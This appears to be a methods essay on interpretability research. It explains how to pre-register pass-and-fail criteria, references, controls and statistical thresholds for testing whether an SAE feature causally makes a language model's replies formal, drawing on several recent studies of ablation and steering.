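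The two cells where the edit and the prompt disagree point to different problems. In 20 cases, casual wording makes the reply informal but lowering F does not, so the wording must also work through something else. The other 15 cases are a bigger problem for the claim. Ablating F makes these replies informal, but a casual request leaves them formal even though it gives F the same average value. Either another part of the request keeps the reply formal, or the ablation produces informality by a route the model doesn't normally use. Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges could reveal some of these abnormal routes.

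This comparison wouldn't work well with the fine-tuned model. As *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains, kappa can't be high when the two rates are very different. If fine-tuning made 75 of the 80 replies informal, kappa could not exceed 0.16, even if every reply the ablation changed was among those 75. For the casual prompt, the maximum is 0.87.

A formal-or-informal label also misses smaller changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the gender in short biographies and asked a model whether each person was a professor or a nurse. The swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did, yet changing a biography to female lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The researcher should therefore also record the classifier's probability that each reply is formal, and compare the changes in that probability.

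### What human raters add

Suppose three people compare the two informal replies to each of the 30 requests where both methods worked, without knowing which method produced which reply. They judge the ablated model's reply the more natural informal answer in 21 cases. This suggests that the edit produces real informal writing rather than damaged text that the classifier mislabels as informal.

The rating doesn't raise the kappa of 0.10. It gives no information about the 35 requests on which the methods disagreed, and a reply that people prefer to the reference's reply isn't necessarily closer to it. The raters may also have preferred the replies for their content. To find out, the researcher would have to ask separately how informal each reply is and how well it answers the request.

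In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) looked for SAE features in Gemma-2-9B-IT that were more active on slang uses of a word than on literal ones, such as "fire" in "That movie was straight fire". Ten features at one layer ranked among the top 100 in English, Hebrew and Russian. Steering along their average direction made text less formal in all three languages and in six others not used in the search. Across those six, average formality on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.548 at the most formal setting to 0.245 at the most informal. Random features did not produce these shifts.

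The automated scores correlated at 0.62 with human ratings of 120 completions, 30 in each of four languages, with one rater per language. This adequately supports an average trend but only weakly supports any single label. The study is good evidence that the features control formality. It doesn't test whether casual requests make the model's replies informal through these features, which the comparison with casual wording is meant to check.

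### The criterion as it should have been written

The original claim, that F "makes replies formal", could mean several things. The casual prompt is the right reference if it means that F carries the effect of the wording to the reply. Before running the main experiment, the researcher could have written:

- Claim: casual wording makes the model's replies informal mainly by lowering F at this layer.
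- Replacement value: F's average on the casual version of the same request, at every token.
- Reference: the unedited model's replies to five casual versions of each request.
- Controls: random features, and features found by the same search after scrambling the "polite" and "casual" labels, all matched to F in dose.
- Allowed side effects: contractions, shorter sentences and a friendlier tone. The language and the substance of the advice must stay the same, and at least 95 of the 100 replies must answer the request.
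- Pass: a recovery of 0.88 to 1.10, a kappa of at least 0.45, random features that change the number of formal replies by less than 10, and scrambled-label features with less than half of F's effect.
- Failure: a 95% interval for recovery or kappa that lies entirely outside the passing range, a control with at least half of F's effect, or a forbidden side effect. Any other result is undecided.

The replacement value affects the comparison of individual replies. Using one average for all requests would erase differences in how much casual wording lowers F from one request to another. Setting F to zero would test whether the model can be formal without F, and casual wording would be a poor reference for that test if casual requests still activate F.

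*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) sets a simple precedent for handling side effects by interpreting an edit's effect on true-or-false questions only if the model still answers "True" or "False". Its main ablation changed the model's predictions by a small amount (an average KL divergence of 0.11), but its random controls changed them by almost nothing. Those controls show that the edit did little general damage, but they weren't matched to the ablation in dose.

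### Where the thresholds come from

The variation between repeats of the reference sets the passing ranges for recovery and kappa, as retraining noise sets the tolerance for a retrained model. Suppose the five casual versions leave between 25 and 36 replies formal. Scored against the first version, which left 30, their recoveries range from (80 − 36)/50 = 0.88 to (80 − 25)/50 = 1.10. Suppose also that the lowest kappa between any two versions is 0.45. Five versions give only a rough range, so more would be better.

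Sampling new replies to the same prompt would underestimate this variation. In a reanalysis of medical questions, Yang, Levy and colleagues found that 14 of 24 effects of changing the prompt were larger than sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a harmless paraphrase. On another set of medical questions, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of a model's answers, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%.

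The researcher therefore also has to check that casual wording has a larger effect than rewording in general, by comparing it with equally polite paraphrases that change a similar share of the tokens. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, raising the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60% increased the rate of changed answers from 6% to 14%.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains how to use an equivalence test to show that an effect, here that of the random control, is negligible. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show this. The researcher sets in advance the largest effect that counts as negligible, then checks whether the 90% interval lies entirely within that margin. Suppose the random ablation makes five formal replies informal and three informal ones formal. The net change is −2, with an interval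 from about −6.6 to +2.6, which is within the margin of 10. A margin of 5 would have required more requests. With 400 requests and the same rates, the interval would be about −4.3 to +0.3 per 100.

Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results. *PRISM* (2026) tests a margin of 7 percentage points that a reviewer suggested after the main outcomes were known. All five intervals fell inside it, but the paper labels the result exploratory because nobody had justified the margin independently.

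Several replies to the same request don't count as separate requests. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) has five conversations for each question and calculates its intervals by resampling whole questions.

### A criterion from a real study

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, fixed a criterion of this kind before opening the test data. Each prompt stated that an expert had chosen a wrong answer, which made three models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. To test whether a model's later explanation of its answer draws on the expert's stated choice, Eftekharizadeh edited the direction that encoded this choice and measured the effect on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt.

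A model passed only if the effect's 95% interval excluded zero and a control direction had less than half of that effect, even at the upper end of its interval. The control's effect also had to lie between −0.10 and +0.10. None of the three main models passed. In the model with the largest effect, the direction clearly beat a random one, and the claim would have looked much stronger if that had been the only control. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect.

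A fourth model passed on one measure, but the edits along the real and control directions differed in size. Eftekharizadeh therefore reported this problem alongside the pass and left the criterion unchanged.

The criterion sets no minimum size for the real effect. In Qwen3-8B, one edit had an effect of 0.000116, about a ten-thousandth of the effect of changing the prompt, and its interval excluded zero. That edit failed for other reasons, but an equally small effect could pass if the control's effect were even smaller. The formality example avoids this problem by requiring a recovery of 0.88.

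### The verdict

F passes on recovery (0.90) and on the random control but fails on kappa, because the whole interval from −0.13 to 0.32 lies below 0.45. The claim that casual wording works mainly through F at this layer therefore fails, and the raters' preference doesn't change that. The researcher never ran the scrambled-label control, so that part has no result. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) uses a separate verdict, "unscoreable", for predictions whose measurement or intervention wasn't valid, and never counts them as passes or fails.

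The weaker claim that F affects formality on average may well be true here, but the researcher should write a new criterion for it and test it on new requests, rather than say that it was the original claim. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for fixing numerical thresholds in advance partly because this keeps researchers from weakening a claim unnoticed after it misses its threshold.

The failure also leaves open the possibility that another feature, F together with other features, or F at a different layer carries the effect of casual wording. Eftekharizadeh likewise treats a failed test as showing only that the evidence doesn't establish the claim for the pathway tested.

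### Matching the claim to a reference

No reference suits every kind of claim. The table gives the best starting point for each.

| Claim | Most suitable reference | Most likely false pass | Most likely false fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary: the model needs F | A matched prompt without the property | The edit damages the model and the behaviour disappears | Another feature takes over |
| Sufficient: F is enough | A matched prompt with the property | The edit opens a pathway the model doesn't normally use | F carries only part of the prompt's effect at that layer |
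| Carries a variable | A causal model if a rule exists; otherwise counterfactual prompts, compared item by item | The search finds a shortcut to the right answers | The prompt also changes something that F doesn't carry |
| Control: F can change the text | Blind human ratings, or a judge checked against them | The text mentions the concept without showing it | The label is slightly wrong, or the edit is too weak |
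| Erased: the information is gone | A model retrained without the relevant data, plus a relearning test | The outputs match, but the ability returns quickly | The threshold is tighter than retraining noise |

The false pass for necessity is especially easy to produce. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), edits were meant to replace a model's original answer with a particular new one. Random edits removed the original answer about as often as edits to the labelled features did, but they almost never produced the new one. On questions about products, random edits succeeded in 7.6% of cases even after a search for the best strength, compared with 41.7% for the labelled features. In the formality example, the researcher should therefore count the replies that become informal, not just those that stop being formal, because a reply that turns into nonsense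 has also stopped being formal.

### When references disagree

If an edit matches the prompt but falls short of the fine-tuned model, the researcher should first score the prompt against the fine-tuned model. Here the prompt scores 0.67 and the edit 0.60, so the two comparisons conflict little. If the prompt had scored 0.95, the edit's shortfall would have needed another explanation.

An edit whose effect matches the fine-tuned model's but is much larger than the prompt's is stronger than the change the model makes in ordinary use. It may still be a good way to control the model. But if the researcher built the edit from the fine-tuned model's activations, the match may come from the subject of the training data.

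When averages agree but individual replies don't, either the reference is noisy or the edit works differently. The kappa between casual wordings helps distinguish the two, and in this example it suggests that the edit works differently. Real steering vectors often show the same mismatch. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven raised the average score for the intended behaviour but moved 29–43% of individual cases the wrong way. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), vectors trained on the same data with different types of prompt had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, despite similar average effects.

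If the edit instead changes fewer replies than the prompt does, but mostly the same ones, the result is more encouraging. It suggests that F carries part of the effect or that the edit is too weak. Kappa could be low because the totals differ, so the researcher should check whether the prompt also changed nearly all the replies that the edit changed.

Human raters may approve of an edit that fails against both models. Their approval supports the claim that the edit controls the model, but not a claim about how the unedited model works. If the edit matches the prompt and raters still don't find the replies informal, the problem is probably in the reference or the classifier. For example, casual wording might make the model use contractions in otherwise stiff replies, and the classifier might count only the contractions.

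Measures can disagree even when the reference is the same. Heimersheim and Nanda expect all reasonable measures to agree when a patching experiment is meant to confirm a claim, and they put most trust in the logit difference when the measures disagree. That advice suits a choice between two words, if the researcher also checks each word's probability. For a whole reply, the criterion has to specify in advance which measure will determine the verdict, because there is no single pair of words to compare.
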